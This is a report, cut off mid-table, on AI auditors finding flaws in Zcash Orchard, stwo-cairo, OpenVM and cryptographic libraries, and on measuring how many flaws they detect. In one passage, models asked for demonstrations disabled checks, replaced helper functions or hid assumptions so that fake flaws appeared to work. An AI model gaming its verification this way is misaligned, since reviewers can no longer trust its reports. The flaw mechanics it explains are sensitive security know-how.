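The timing of the discovery is better evidence that the model mattered. Taylor Hornby, the security researcher who ran that audit, began using AI tools on Zcash as soon as Shielded Labs hired him in April, but he found the flaw only after Opus 4.8 came out. The comparison is still imperfect, because his earlier runs may have looked at other code, and a model that finds a flaw in one run can miss it in the next.

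### How Hornby found the flaw and Zcash fixed it

Hornby knew Zcash well. Alimi and colleagues name him among the people they prepared their 2021 report for. He built his own framework of audit agents and used it, with Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, to look for soundness and privacy flaws in Halo2 and the Orchard circuit. Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026) reports that one of the agents flagged the double-spending flaw at around 6 p.m. on May 29. An AI therefore found the flaw, although an expert had built the tool and chosen where to look.

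To confirm the flaw, Hornby and Claude wrote a demonstration against a similar circuit and then tested the real one. Hornby then ran a full attack on his own machine, using a private test network that applies the same validation rules as the live network. The attack kept doubling the value of a note until the test wallet held more than 10 million ZEC. None of these transactions reached a public network. The full demonstration took roughly six hours to develop, and Claude needed little guidance beyond a few hints.

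Hornby reported the flaw shortly before midnight to engineers at the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL). Less than two days had passed from the model's release to a confirmed report. That doesn't include the work of building the framework, the weeks Hornby had already spent auditing Zcash, or the years of experience that helped him choose which code to examine.

The repair was small. The corrected code ties the first copy of the base point to the real one, and the existing constraint carries the value to all the other copies. Deploying it was harder because any change to a circuit also changes the key the network uses to verify proofs. About 70 hours after Hornby's report, an emergency update made the network reject all Orchard transactions. A second update restored Orchard a day later with the corrected circuit.

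zkSecurity (2026) then spent a week auditing Orchard and Halo2 with two consultants, alongside a Lean proof about a hand-translated version of the circuit. They found no further issue that affected the deployed protocol. The firm's AI auditor, zkao, did flag two weaknesses in reusable components, but Orchard doesn't use those components in a way that exposes it to either.

### Whether anyone had already used the flaw

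There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before the fix, but exploitation can't be ruled out cryptographically. An attacker only had to change private inputs, which the proof hides by design, and the resulting nullifiers look like any others. Investigators can search the public record for suspicious patterns, such as many notes split and later recombined, but according to OSV such analysis is inconclusive because ordinary activity varies so much.

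The turnstile shows only that no more value has left Orchard than entered it, which means the total supply outside the pool is intact. Counterfeits could still be inside the pool, or could have left in place of genuine coins. If an attacker had withdrawn 20 counterfeit coins from the pool of 100 in the example above, honest users would notice only when they tried to withdraw more than the remaining 80. The turnstile would not detect theft, because theft creates no new money. The victim might eventually find that a note was unspendable, but a stolen key could have the same effect.

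In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Shielded Labs argues that exploitation was unlikely because many of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw, and because Hornby was one of the most skilled people looking and had the newest tools. NCC Group's review excluded the circuit, which weakens the first argument. The fast response is more reassuring, because it left an attacker only a few days to find the flaw with Opus 4.8, but it offers no reassurance about the four years before. Shielded Labs itself tells users not to rely on its judgment.

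Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, concludes that no one can know whether anyone used the flaw to steal money. Shielded Labs hopes to settle at least the question of supply by opening a new pool that Orchard coins can reach only through the turnstile. If owners tried to move more than Orchard's recorded balance, the excess would reveal counterfeiting. Otherwise, the new pool's total would still be correct, although a few counterfeits could have replaced genuine coins whose owners had lost their keys.

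The migration would not identify which coins were counterfeit. One commenter on the Shielded Labs post pointed out that a counterfeiter could migrate first and leave honest owners stranded. The uncertainty lowered ZEC's price even without a known attack. The price fell by over 40 percent after the disclosure according to BlockSec, and by roughly 60 percent according to Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News.

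### A missing value in stwo-cairo's hash

Starknet runs transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and sends Ethereum a proof that they followed the rules. That proof is the only protection against theft of users' assets, and StarkWare's stwo-cairo is the proof system that has to provide it. Sun put the value of those assets at roughly $400 million in early July 2026.

The flaw that Axiom's AI auditor found in June 2026 was in the argument that ties groups of constraints together. One group may use a value that another group supplies, and the verifier has to check that the values used match the values supplied. stwo-cairo does this with LogUp, which turns the comparison into a sum of fractions. In its simplest form, each use of a value v adds 1/(X − v), where X is a random challenge, and each supply of v subtracts the same fraction. If one group uses 5, 5 and 8 and another supplies the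 same values, the sum is 0. If the first group uses 9 instead of 8, it becomes 1/(X − 9) − 1/(X − 8), which is never 0.

The prover sends a subtotal for each group, and the verifier checks that the subtotals add up to zero. The prover must not be able to adjust a subtotal to make the total come out right. But the code left the memory subtotal out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, so a dishonest prover could set it to whatever number cancelled the errors elsewhere.

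A prover could have used this flaw to prove that invalid transactions followed the rules. On Starknet, only the authorised prover could have done so, but in a system that accepts proofs from anyone, the flaw would have put every asset at risk.

zkSecurity had audited a July 2025 version of this StarkWare code, and formal verification in Lean covered some of the circuits. The audited version did not have the flaw, because it included the subtotal in the hash. Axiom first wrote that the flaw had survived this audit, but later corrected the claim. A reorganisation of the code in June 2026 removed the subtotal from the hash, along with a length check that the audit had relied on. Axiom reported the flaw on June 5, so it can have existed for only a few days. This is a good argument for repeated AI audits, because few projects could pay for a full human audit after every change to their code.

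Both of stwo-cairo's verifiers accepted the auditor's forged proof, including the one written in Cairo for checking proofs inside other proofs. StarkWare fixed the flaw soon after the report and paid Axiom a bounty.

### An unchecked hint in OpenVM's pairing library

Axiom's own zkVM, OpenVM, had a critical flaw too, and zkSecurity's AI auditor found it. The flaw (CVE-2026-46669) was in a guest library, which is ready-made code for programs that run inside the zkVM. This library checks equations between pairings. A pairing combines two elliptic-curve points into an element of a larger number system. In Groth16 and several other proof and signature systems, the final check is whether a product of pairings equals 1, and the library has to perform this check correctly.

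zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* (2026) explains the calculation. The first step produces an intermediate value f. The second raises f to a fixed power h, and the equation holds if f^h = 1. That exponent has more than 800 digits, which makes the second step very expensive to prove. A shortcut relies on the fact that f^h = 1 exactly when f is an r-th power, for another fixed number r. The prover can find a number c with c^r = f outside the proof and supply it as a hint. The program then only has to check the hint.

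The same trick works modulo 17 with h = r = 4. The number 13 passes the slow test because 13⁴ = 1 modulo 17, and it passes the quick test with the hint c = 3 because 3⁴ = 81, which is 13 modulo 17. The number 2 fails both tests because 2⁴ is 16 rather than 1, and no fourth power equals 2 modulo 17.

OpenVM uses a faster variant that needs a second hint, a scaling factor that multiplies f before the comparison. In Novakovic and Eagen's paper describing the method, the scaling factor must come from a restricted set. The library rejected a c of zero but never checked the scaling factor. In the small example, someone allowed to multiply 2 by any number first can easily turn it into a fourth power, which makes the test meaningless. The library also skipped the slow calculation whenever the quick one succeeded, so no second check could catch the error.

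A dishonest prover could have made any false pairing equation appear true. Programs that relied on the library might then have accepted forged signatures or Groth16 proofs, and a blockchain that emulated Ethereum inside OpenVM could have computed wrong results. The flaw was not in OpenVM's proving system, which would have correctly proved that the program ran and accepted a false equation.

Earlier AI scans had not found the flaw. zkSecurity first scanned OpenVM with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3, using both a simple prompt and skills written by its experts, and repeated the scans when Opus 4.7 and Codex 5.4 were released. The models made valid observations and confidently rated several of them critical or high, but none was exploitable. zkSecurity then ran zkao for more than nine and a half hours, and the flaw stood out on a quick reading of its many findings.

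zkSecurity's explanation is that a zkVM is too interconnected for a simple setup. Two modules can each be secure on their own and insecure together, so an agent that reads one module has to pass on what that module assumes, which is difficult to do briefly and completely. That is plausible for zkVMs in general, but this particular flaw sits in a single function. The missing condition is stated in the academic paper, and the part of zkao that found the flaw goes back and forth between the code and the related literature. Access to the right paper may therefore have mattered more than an overview of the whole system. zkSecurity also sells zkao, so it has an interest in the comparison with plain models.

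zkao wrote a small demonstration along with its report, and zkSecurity's staff needed only a quick manual check before contacting OpenVM's developers, who agreed that the flaw was critical. The human check was still necessary. When zkSecurity had earlier tried to sort findings by asking models for working demonstrations, the models often produced ones that ran successfully even though the flaw wasn't real. They disabled checks, replaced helper functions or hid assumptions in the setup. Reviewing these demonstrations took longer than reviewing the original reports.

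The fix requires three of the scaling factor's six components to be zero, which is enough to keep the factor in the permitted set. OpenVM 1.6.0 includes the fix, and zkSecurity says that, as far as it knows, all partners building on OpenVM have upgraded.

The Miden flaw that Dahlgren reported had a similar cause, but it is harder to classify as found by AI. AI agents built the tools that exposed it, but those tools can flag a problem without any model reading the code.

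### Eleven bugs in two cryptographic libraries

AI auditors have also found flaws in more conventional cryptographic libraries. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes seven confirmed bugs in CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography. *AI meets Cryptography 3* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports four more in bron-crypto, Bron Labs' library for protocols in which several parties share control of a key. Language models using zkSecurity's skills found ten of the eleven bugs, and zkao found the other, an encryption bug in CIRCL. People at zkSecurity validated every bug before reporting it, and the maintainers have fixed them all.

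| Library and component | What was wrong | Possible consequence | AI's severity rating | Maintainer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCL, shared RSA keys | Large numbers lost precision through rounding | Wrong key shares | Critical | Low |
| CIRCL, equality proof | The prover could set the security level | Forged proofs | High | Low |
| CIRCL, combined BLS signatures | No check that the signed messages differ | Forged combined signatures | Medium | High |
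| CIRCL, equality proof | A minus sign disappeared before hashing | Proof of a false statement | High | Low |
| CIRCL, HPKE encryption | A wrong operator skipped a check | Missing shared secret accepted | Medium | Medium |
| CIRCL, shared RSA keys | Integer overflow and premature rounding | Invalid signatures | High | Medium |
| CIRCL, attribute-based encryption | One share contained the whole secret | Any key could decrypt any message | Critical | Critical |
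| bron-crypto, shared ECDSA keys | Two values were swapped | Failed signing, so funds could get stuck | Critical | High |
| bron-crypto, Poseidon hash | Each new piece of input erased the last | Wrong hashes | High | Low |
| bron-crypto, curve check | The answer was inverted | Invalid points accepted, valid ones rejected | High | Medium |
| bron-crypto, zero check | The code tested for one instead of zero | Wrong field arithmetic | Low | Low |

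The bug in attribute-based encryption was probably the most serious. This kind of encryption lets a sender lock a message with a rule, such as "works in finance AND is based in the USA". The CIRCL library enforces an AND by splitting a secret into two shares that are useless separately. A secret of 10 might become 7 and 3, with the 7 chosen at random. CIRCL's code generated the random share but then overwrote it, so the split was always 10 and 0. The two shares still added up to the secret, so legitimate users could still decrypt their messages.

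The library wraps every rule in an extra AND, and every user's key satisfies one side of it. That side received the whole secret, so every key could open every message. Without the extra AND, the wrong share might have weakened only some rules. Chaliasos and Pham think many models would have detected the coding error but classed it as a matter of tidiness, whereas zkao identified its effect on the scheme.

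The missing minus sign is a subtler example. The proof is meant to show that two public numbers have the same secret exponent. Before hashing the numbers to compute a challenge, the code converted them to bytes and dropped their signs. Neither the arithmetic nor the conversion was wrong by itself, but together they meant that for about half of all honest proofs, someone could change the sign of one number, making the statement false, and the verifier would still accept the proof.

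The AI auditors judged severity poorly. They rated seven of the eleven bugs higher than the maintainers did, one lower, and three the same. Some of the disagreement reflects what the ratings measure. Cloudflare's bounty programme considers the effect on Cloudflare's own services, so it gave a low rating to a bug that completely broke the soundness of a proof. Other users of the library might reasonably rate it higher. The models didn't have access to the programs that call these libraries, and may have rated the bugs by their worst possible effect. The one bug they underrated, in combined BLS signatures, allows a widely known attack.

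The bron-crypto bugs were much easier to find than the Orchard flaw. Chaliasos and Pham call them essentially "typo" bugs, which popular coding agents can detect even with older models. They report that repeated scans with the same model and a similar prompt produced roughly the same findings. Bron Labs had fixed several of the bugs in a single batch of changes, and Chaliasos and Pham suspect that its developers had run a similar scan.

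These eleven bugs are also a small selection of the scans' findings. The bron-crypto scans alone produced 30 findings, most of which the developers fixed before zkSecurity could validate them. Across more than 200 cryptographic projects, zkSecurity's scans produced over a thousand candidates. The firm's experts have to check each one before reporting it, so they started with popular, well-maintained projects. The confirmed bugs therefore can't provide a reliable estimate of how many of the other candidates are real.

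## Detection rates on known bugs and the value of a clean report

The flaws described so far show that AI auditors can find serious mistakes, but not how many they miss. Estimating that requires running an auditor on code with known bugs and measuring the share it reports, called the detection rate. This rate matters most when an auditor finds nothing serious, because the developer then has to decide how far to trust a clean report.

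### The zkbugs tests

zkSecurity tested circom-auditor on zkbugs, its public collection of vulnerabilities in zero-knowledge circuits. It ran the tool once per bug with Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and once with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex. It removed each project's version history, so that the models couldn't read the fix, and switched off web access, so that they couldn't look the bug up.

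In the isolated test, the auditor received only the vulnerable circuit and the circuits it depends on. In the whole-codebase test, which was possible for 56 of the 70 bugs, it received the entire project in which the bug first appeared. A bug counted as found only if the final report described that particular bug.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated circuits | 66 of 70 (94%, interval 86–98%) | 64 of 70 (91%, interval 83–96%) |
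| Whole codebases | 40 of 56 (71%, interval 59–82%) | 14 of 56 (25%, interval 16–38%) |

The 95 percent intervals account for sampling error as if zkbugs were a random sample of the bugs an auditor might meet. It isn't, so the real uncertainty is larger. The two models' detection rates are too close to rank on isolated circuits but far apart on whole codebases.

The two rows cover different numbers of bugs, but the 56 bugs tested both ways can be compared. With Opus 4.8, the tool missed only four isolated bugs in total, so it found at least 52 of these 56 in isolation. It found 40 in the whole codebases, so it missed at least 12 there that it caught in isolation. With GPT-5.5, it missed at least 36 such bugs. The models could evidently recognise most of these bugs but had difficulty finding them in a large amount of code.

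zkSecurity suspects that GPT-5.5 did worse because Codex has a smaller context window, so that it had to summarise or skip parts of the larger projects. The running times fit that explanation. The median run with Opus 4.8 went from 14 minutes on isolated circuits to 19 on whole codebases, while the median run with GPT-5.5 went from 9 minutes to 8, although it had far more code to read.

The 25 percent may therefore reflect the setup as much as the model. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) compared 24 combinations of model and agent software on an ordinary web codebase whose flaws were not yet public. The order was reversed there, with GPT-5.5 finding an average of 86.5 confirmed security flaws per run and Opus 4.8 finding 49.5. The study's software gives the model a batch of preselected files at a time, which perhaps suits GPT-5.5 better than a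 whole project does. A buyer can't assume that a detection rate will stay the same if the model, its software or the type of code changes.

### Conventional tools on the same bugs

In July 2026, Kolozyan and colleagues published a test of six Circom tools that don't use language models. Their test also has 70 isolated bugs and 56 in whole projects, and one of the researchers, Stefanos Chaliasos, works at zkSecurity, so the two sources almost certainly use the same bugs. The other 14 projects no longer compile because their code or the libraries they need are out of date.

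Between them, the six tools found 32 of the 70 isolated bugs (46 percent) and 11 of the 56 bugs in whole projects (20 percent). Errors and timeouts explain some of the misses. Civer, which tries to prove properties of the constraints, found 20 isolated bugs but stopped with an error on 26 and timed out on 14.

| Root cause | Found in isolation | Found in whole projects |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraints on inputs | 10 of 22 | 3 of 18 |
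| Ordinary logic mistranslated into equations | 9 of 18 | 3 of 13 |
| Unsafe reuse of a component | 4 of 10 | 2 of 7 |
| Value assigned but never constrained | 6 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Flawed circuit design | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Arithmetic that wraps around | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Specification implemented wrongly | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Other programming errors | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

(The study's text gives 20 percent for assigned-but-unconstrained bugs in whole projects. The count of 2 of 5 is the one that fits the total of 11.)

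The tools found every isolated bug in which a developer assigned a value and forgot to constrain it, but none of the six design flaws, which an auditor can recognise only by knowing what the circuit is for. One would expect this from tools that mostly look for values the constraints leave free.

zkSecurity argues that a language model can catch design flaws because it reads a circuit much as a human reviewer does. It hasn't published a breakdown by cause, but the totals support the argument to some extent. Every conventional tool missed the same 38 isolated bugs. Since circom-auditor with Opus 4.8 missed only four bugs in all, it must have found at least 34 of those 38, including at least two of the six design flaws.

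However, the two sources score the conventional tools differently. zkSecurity credits one of them, Circomspect, with finding 13 of the 56 bugs in whole projects. Kolozyan and colleagues credit Circomspect with one correct detection, and all six tools together with fewer than 13. zkSecurity says its 13 detections come from generic warnings about coding style. It probably counted a warning in the right place as a detection, whereas Kolozyan and colleagues checked by hand whether unclear output identified the bug.

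Opus 4.8's 40 of 56 is far ahead of the best conventional tool under either scoring. The disagreement matters a great deal for GPT-5.5, though, because its 14 of 56 is level with Circomspect by zkSecurity's count and far ahead of it by the other.

### Limits of the scores

The models may have seen the answers in training. zkSecurity announced in February 2025, more than a year before Opus 4.8 came out, that zkbugs had grown to 89 documented bugs, and many of the original audit reports are public too. Deleting a project's history doesn't remove what a model has already learned. zkSecurity therefore treats its scores as upper bounds and considers the gaps between tools and between the two tests more reliable. The drop on whole codebases suggests that the models weren't relying on memory alone, because recalling a bug should be at least as easy in the original project, where the names and files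 are familiar.

Researchers can avoid the problem by testing models on flaws that became known after the models' release. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) did this for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. It used 22 real attacks from after the release of every model tested, and the best AI agent detected 65 percent of the flaws behind them. On an older set of 120 flaws from public audit contests, most of them probably available during training, the best agent had detected 47.5 percent.

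Detection therefore didn't collapse on new flaws. This doesn't show that new flaws are easier to find, because the two sets differ in other ways. Each of the 22 cases had exactly one flaw, which was serious enough for someone to steal money with it. The ranking of the models also changed. One version of Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on the contest flaws and last on the real attacks. A score on public bugs therefore seems a poor basis for choosing between models.

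The zkbugs tests also cover only a small part of high-assurance cryptographic code, because all of the bugs are in Circom circuits. The Orchard circuit uses a different library, and the flaw in stwo-cairo was in the code that computes challenges, which a Circom circuit doesn't contain. There appears to be no published detection rate for AI auditors on either kind of code. In the survey by Kolozyan and colleagues, 60 percent of practitioners called flaws in proof systems hard to detect by hand, and only 15 percent thought that existing tools, including language models, covered them adequately.

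The scores are probably out of date in other respects. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6, but no zkbugs results for newer models seem to have appeared. In Anthropic's test on logic bugs, newer models did much better than older ones at finding bugs without help, so a rerun would probably give higher scores, especially on whole codebases.

Better agent software may help too. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026) tests agents that click through an application to look for planted defects, a very different task from auditing a circuit. Opus 5.5 found 73 percent of the defects when it ran in Claude Code and 42 percent in a simpler setup.

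### False alarms

Every circuit in zkbugs contains a bug, and neither source counted false reports. An auditor that reported every conceivable mistake in every circuit would therefore get a perfect score, even though its reports would be useless.

Published figures for AI auditors of zero-knowledge code are hard to find. When zkSecurity released version 2.0 of zkao, it said the agents learn from customers' feedback to reduce false positives, but gave no rate. In *zkCraft*, Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026) report few false positives on Circom code, but the language model has a narrow role in their tool. The model suggests changes to the program, and the tool must then back each alarm with a proof that anyone can check.

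For ordinary software, the measured rate of false reports varies widely. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted a report as false if reviewers rejected it, couldn't settle it or couldn't demonstrate it. By that standard, 12 percent of the security reports from Opus 4.8 were false, as were 6.5 percent of those from GPT-5.5. Across all 24 combinations, the rate ranged from 5.5 to 34.5 percent.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, ran two coding agents on current open-source projects and got much worse results for one of them:

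| Agent and model | False reports, C and C++ projects | False reports, Java projects |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 of 54 (74%) | 63 of 77 (82%) |

Codex itself classified these reports, including its own, as true or false, so the comparison may be biased in its favor. The researchers checked 621 of its classifications across all the tools in the study and agreed with 94 percent. In a separate set of known Java vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 82 percent and Codex found 64 percent, so the difference is probably due at least partly to Claude Code reporting bugs more readily.

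An auditor can reduce false alarms by checking its own findings before reporting them, as circom-auditor does in its judging stage, but the check also discards real flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the models rejected 1,232 of their own reports, and later review found that 680 of these were correct. Many of the 680 duplicated reports that the models had kept, but even with duplicates excluded, self-checking removed about one in ten of the models' correct findings. A strict filter therefore produces more clean reports, some of them for flawed code. This is a good reason to read circom-auditor's list of unproven leads even when its report has no confirmed flaw.

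### What a clean report is worth

The chance that code with a clean report still has a serious flaw depends on both the auditor's detection rate and how likely a flaw was before the audit.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 percent of projects like this one have exactly one serious flaw. Out of 1,000 such projects, 300 have a flaw and 700 don't. An auditor that finds about 71 percent of flaws catches 214 and misses 86. If all 700 sound projects get clean reports, there are 786 clean reports, and 86 of them are for flawed projects. After a clean report, the chance of a flaw is 86 in 786, or about 11 percent.

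In general, with a prior chance p and a detection rate d, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

The table applies this to three of the zkbugs scores.

| Detection rate | Flaws missed, of 300 | Total clean reports | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (Opus 4.8, isolated circuits) | 17 | 717 | 2% |
| 71% (Opus 4.8, whole codebases) | 86 | 786 | 11% |
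| 25% (GPT-5.5, whole codebases) | 225 | 925 | 24% |

The first two rows come from the same tool and model. A developer who had a whole codebase audited but relied on the score for isolated circuits would think the remaining risk was about 2 percent when it was closer to 11 percent. Auditing a large project one circuit at a time, as zkSecurity recommends, may bring the detection rate nearer to 94 percent. But someone then has to check that the parts cover the whole project, and flaws that arise from combining circuits become harder to see.

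At the lowest detection rate in the table, a clean report is nearly worthless. It lowers the estimated risk only from 30 percent to 24 percent, and a developer reassured by it might be worse off than one who never ran the tool.

The risk that remains after a clean report is sensitive to both the detection rate and the prior chance of a flaw. With a 30 percent prior, the 95 percent interval for the 71 percent detection rate, 59 to 82 percent, gives a remaining risk of between 7 and 15 percent. At the 71 percent rate, a clean report lowers a 10 percent prior to 3 percent and a 60 percent prior to 30 percent. New and complicated code that nobody else has reviewed should start with a high prior, so a clean report on it leaves more risk than the same report on mature code.

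False alarms don't change the percentages in the table if they are equally common on flawed and sound projects. If the auditor also raised a false alarm on half of the projects in each group, it would issue half as many clean reports in each, leaving the percentages the same. People would, however, have to investigate the extra alarms.

The way zkSecurity counted misses makes the table slightly too pessimistic. Some reports that missed the known bug may have listed another serious problem, so a developer who received one would not have had a clean report.

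### Repeated runs and shared blind spots

A full run of circom-auditor takes well under half an hour, so a user can easily run it again to try to reduce the 11 percent chance of a flaw after one clean report. If the second run had an independent 71 percent chance of finding each of the 86 remaining flaws, it would miss about 25. The chance of a flaw after two clean reports would then be 25 in 725, or about 3 percent.

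zkSecurity calls a single scan "a coin flip", but two runs of one model share blind spots, so the second is less likely to find a flaw that the first one missed.

Suppose that 180 of the 300 flaws are easy and 120 are hard, and that each run has a 95 percent chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 35 percent chance of finding any given hard one. The overall detection rate is still 71 percent. The first run misses 9 easy flaws and 78 hard ones. The second run finds nearly all of the remaining easy flaws but only 27 of the hard ones, which leaves about 51. The chance of a flaw after two clean reports is then 51 in 751, or about 7 percent. In the extreme case, where the model always finds certain flaws and never finds the others, a second clean report leaves the risk at 11 percent.

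Studies differ on how close real auditors come to that extreme. In *GUITAR-Bench*, a DeepSeek model found 21.1 percent of the defects in a single run and 35.8 percent in four runs combined, while four independent runs would have found about 61 percent. A GLM model went from 24.7 to 45.3 percent, while independent runs would have found about 68 percent. For both models, the second run found only about half as many new defects as an independent run would have.

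In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) found even less variation in what the models detected. They ran five setups of Claude models five times each on small web applications. When a setup found a known flaw at least once, it found that flaw in all five runs 85 percent of the time. One setup, with Claude Opus 4.6, found the same 25 flaws and missed the same others in every run. The researchers work for Snyk, which sells the conventional tool that defined the list of known flaws, but this shouldn't much affect how consistent a model's results are from run to run.

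By contrast, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that no model gave consistent results over three runs and compares most of them to a coin toss. The findings may be compatible, since a model should find a familiar mistake in a short program almost every time, always miss a flaw it can't recognise, and vary most on flaws between these extremes. The kernel vulnerability that OpenAI's o3 found in 8 of 100 runs was presumably one of these intermediate flaws. Two clean reports from one model justify less confidence than the 3 percent suggests, because a developer doesn't know which kind of flaw the code contains.

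Agreement between runs is also weak evidence that an alarm is real. One of Snyk's test programs contains a function that appears to run a database query but only prints the text. All 25 runs on that program reported a database vulnerability that wasn't there.

Running a different model should help more than rerunning the same one. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, the best combination of model and software found 60 percent of the 265 confirmed security flaws in its two runs, and 38 of the flaws each appeared in only one model's reports.

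But different models also miss some of the same bugs. Galea Curmi and Wilde list 841 confirmed findings, including ordinary bugs as well as security flaws. Of these, 65 turned up only in other parts of the project, and not in any of the 48 runs in their main comparison. Li and colleagues found that Codex and Claude Code, which use models from different companies, detected largely the same vulnerabilities. Both tended to miss flaws in larger files. In one file of more than 17,000 lines, both missed a memory leak because neither identified the project's own function for allocating memory.

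In that case, the agents lacked information, and more runs would have been an inefficient way to supply it. When Li and colleagues gave the agents a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, detection of memory leaks rose from 68 to 90 percent for Codex and from 80 to 96 percent for Claude Code. For a cryptographic circuit, the equivalent might be a precise specification or the academic paper that the code implements. After a first clean report, a second run with that kind of information is probably more useful than a repeat of the first.

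### From known bugs to unknown ones

All of these rates come from bugs that people had already found. For example, Kolozyan and colleagues assembled many of the zkbugs cases from audit reports and public disclosures. If the things that make a flaw hard for people to find, such as an assumption spread over several files, also make it hard for a model to find, models will detect a smaller share of undiscovered flaws than of known ones.

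In the example with easy and hard flaws, suppose that a human audit has already removed the easy ones, and that the chance of a remaining serious flaw is still 30 percent. The AI auditor finds hard flaws 35 percent of the time, so a clean report lowers the risk to about 22 percent, compared with 11 percent for the original mix. An AI auditor may therefore add the least assurance to the code that people have checked most carefully, even though its benchmark score hasn't changed.

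Circom-auditor also has an advantage on zkbugs because both its instructions and the collection draw on mistakes that auditors have already seen. Searching for familiar patterns is worthwhile because developers repeat them. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned fixes for past vulnerabilities into 1,033 search rules, applied them to 14 programs with the help of language models, and obtained evidence for 644 findings by running the code. But they explicitly exclude one-off design flaws from the system's scope. A clean result from such a search is mainly evidence that the code doesn't repeat an old mistake.

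The detection rate on unknown flaws could be higher than the pessimistic example suggests, though nobody has measured it for cryptographic code. The Orchard flaw and the 34 or more bugs that all six conventional tools missed show that AI auditors don't have exactly the same blind spots as people or conventional tools. A flaw that has survived because human reviewers find the code tedious might be fairly easy for a model to catch.

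Developers could measure how often clean reports are wrong by keeping dated reports, with the exact versions of the auditor and the code, and counting how many later prove wrong. The count would be too low at first, because some flaws would still be undiscovered, but the models would not have learned the answers in training. Developers could also plant new flaws in sound circuits and run the auditor on both the original and altered versions, which would measure false alarms as well as missed flaws. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, so the two methods would complement each other.

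## How AI-found and human-found flaws differ

The detection rates in the previous section come from flaws that people had already found, so they don't show whether AI auditors tend to find different ones. A developer has good reason to pay for both AI and human audits if they find different kinds of flaw; otherwise, an AI audit is mainly a cheaper way to do the same job. So far, AI auditors have mostly found familiar kinds of mistake, sometimes in code that people had not checked, or not recently. But the public record contains very few AI-found flaws, and it depends on much more than what the auditors can find.

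### What people have found

The survey by Chaliasos and colleagues, which covers 141 flaws from 2018 to 2024, is the largest analysis of human-found flaws. They read 107 audit reports, 75 of which contained flaws specific to proof systems, and kept only the critical and high-impact flaws. They added flaws from separate disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects. Only five of the 75 reports mention specialised circuit-checking tools, and ten mention conventional tools such as fuzzers, so auditors probably found most of these flaws by reading the code.

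The survey sorts the flaws into four layers: the circuit, the compiler that turns it into equations, the proof system, and the integration code that lets an application use the proofs.

| Layer | Audit reports | Separate disclosures | Bug trackers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 86 | 10 | 3 | 99 |
| Compiler | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Proof system | 7 | 5 | 11 | 23 |
| Integration | 8 | 1 | 4 | 13 |
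| Total | 101 | 16 | 24 | 141 |

Circuits account for 85 percent of the flaws in audit reports but only 3 of the 24 in bug trackers, probably because clients pay auditors to read the clients' own new circuits and get the compiler and proof system from someone else. Circuit flaws therefore make up a large share of the total partly because of where people looked.

Attackers may look for flaws in areas that the survey by Chaliasos and colleagues barely covers. The two live exploits that zkSecurity reported relied on a skipped setup step, but the survey excluded setup ceremonies and contains only one setup flaw of any kind.

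A missing or wrong check caused most of the flaws. Mistranslated logic, missing constraints on inputs, and values that developers assigned but never constrained accounted for 73 of the 99 circuit flaws. Unsafe reuse of components accounted for nine, arithmetic that wraps around for eight, and bad design for four. Of the 23 proof-system flaws, 16 were in verifiers that checked too little or calculated wrongly. In 10 of the 13 integration flaws, the code did not properly validate data that the circuit relied on.

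A 2025 flaw in Polygon's zkEVM, a zkVM for Ethereum programs, is a simple example of mistranslated logic. Cantina, a security firm, explains that the prover supplies a quotient and a remainder to prove a division. The constraints must check that divisor × quotient + remainder equals the original number, and that the remainder is smaller than the divisor. Polygon's code compared the remainder with the original number instead, so it would accept that 101 divided by 10 is 9, remainder 11. Polygon has corrected the comparison.

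The three other main flaws Cantina picks out from 2025 are the Solana hashing flaw, a missing constraint in RISC Zero's zkVM, and a flaw in Plonky2, a proof-system library that could add an unintended entry when padding its lookup tables. Cantina doesn't mention AI in connection with finding any of the four.

Other catalogues add less than their size suggests, because they overlap. A tracker run by the research group 0xPARC lists real bugs and common types of vulnerability, according to SourcePulse's *zk-bug-tracker*. zkSecurity's zkbugs draws on that tracker and on the survey, according to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *zkbugs*. Of the 70 Circom bugs that Kolozyan and colleagues used to test tools, 29 came from the survey and 41 were additions. The human-found record also doesn't give a stable ranking of causes. Missing input constraints are the most common cause among those 70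 bugs, at 31 percent, ahead of mistranslated logic at 26 percent, but among the survey's circuit flaws, mistranslated logic accounts for 34 percent and missing input constraints for 25 percent.

These lists also influence what auditors find next. Auditors at the security firm Veridise found the 0xPARC tracker especially helpful when they began auditing circuits, because it gave them concrete things to look for. Experts often write similar lists into AI auditors' instructions, so one would expect AI auditors to find similar flaws.

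### What AI auditors have found

Only about seven flaws in code that creates or checks zero-knowledge proofs seem to be publicly credited to an AI auditor and have a published cause. In the table, a dash means the finders didn't say how old the flaw was.

| Flaw | Layer | Cause | Severity | Age when found | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
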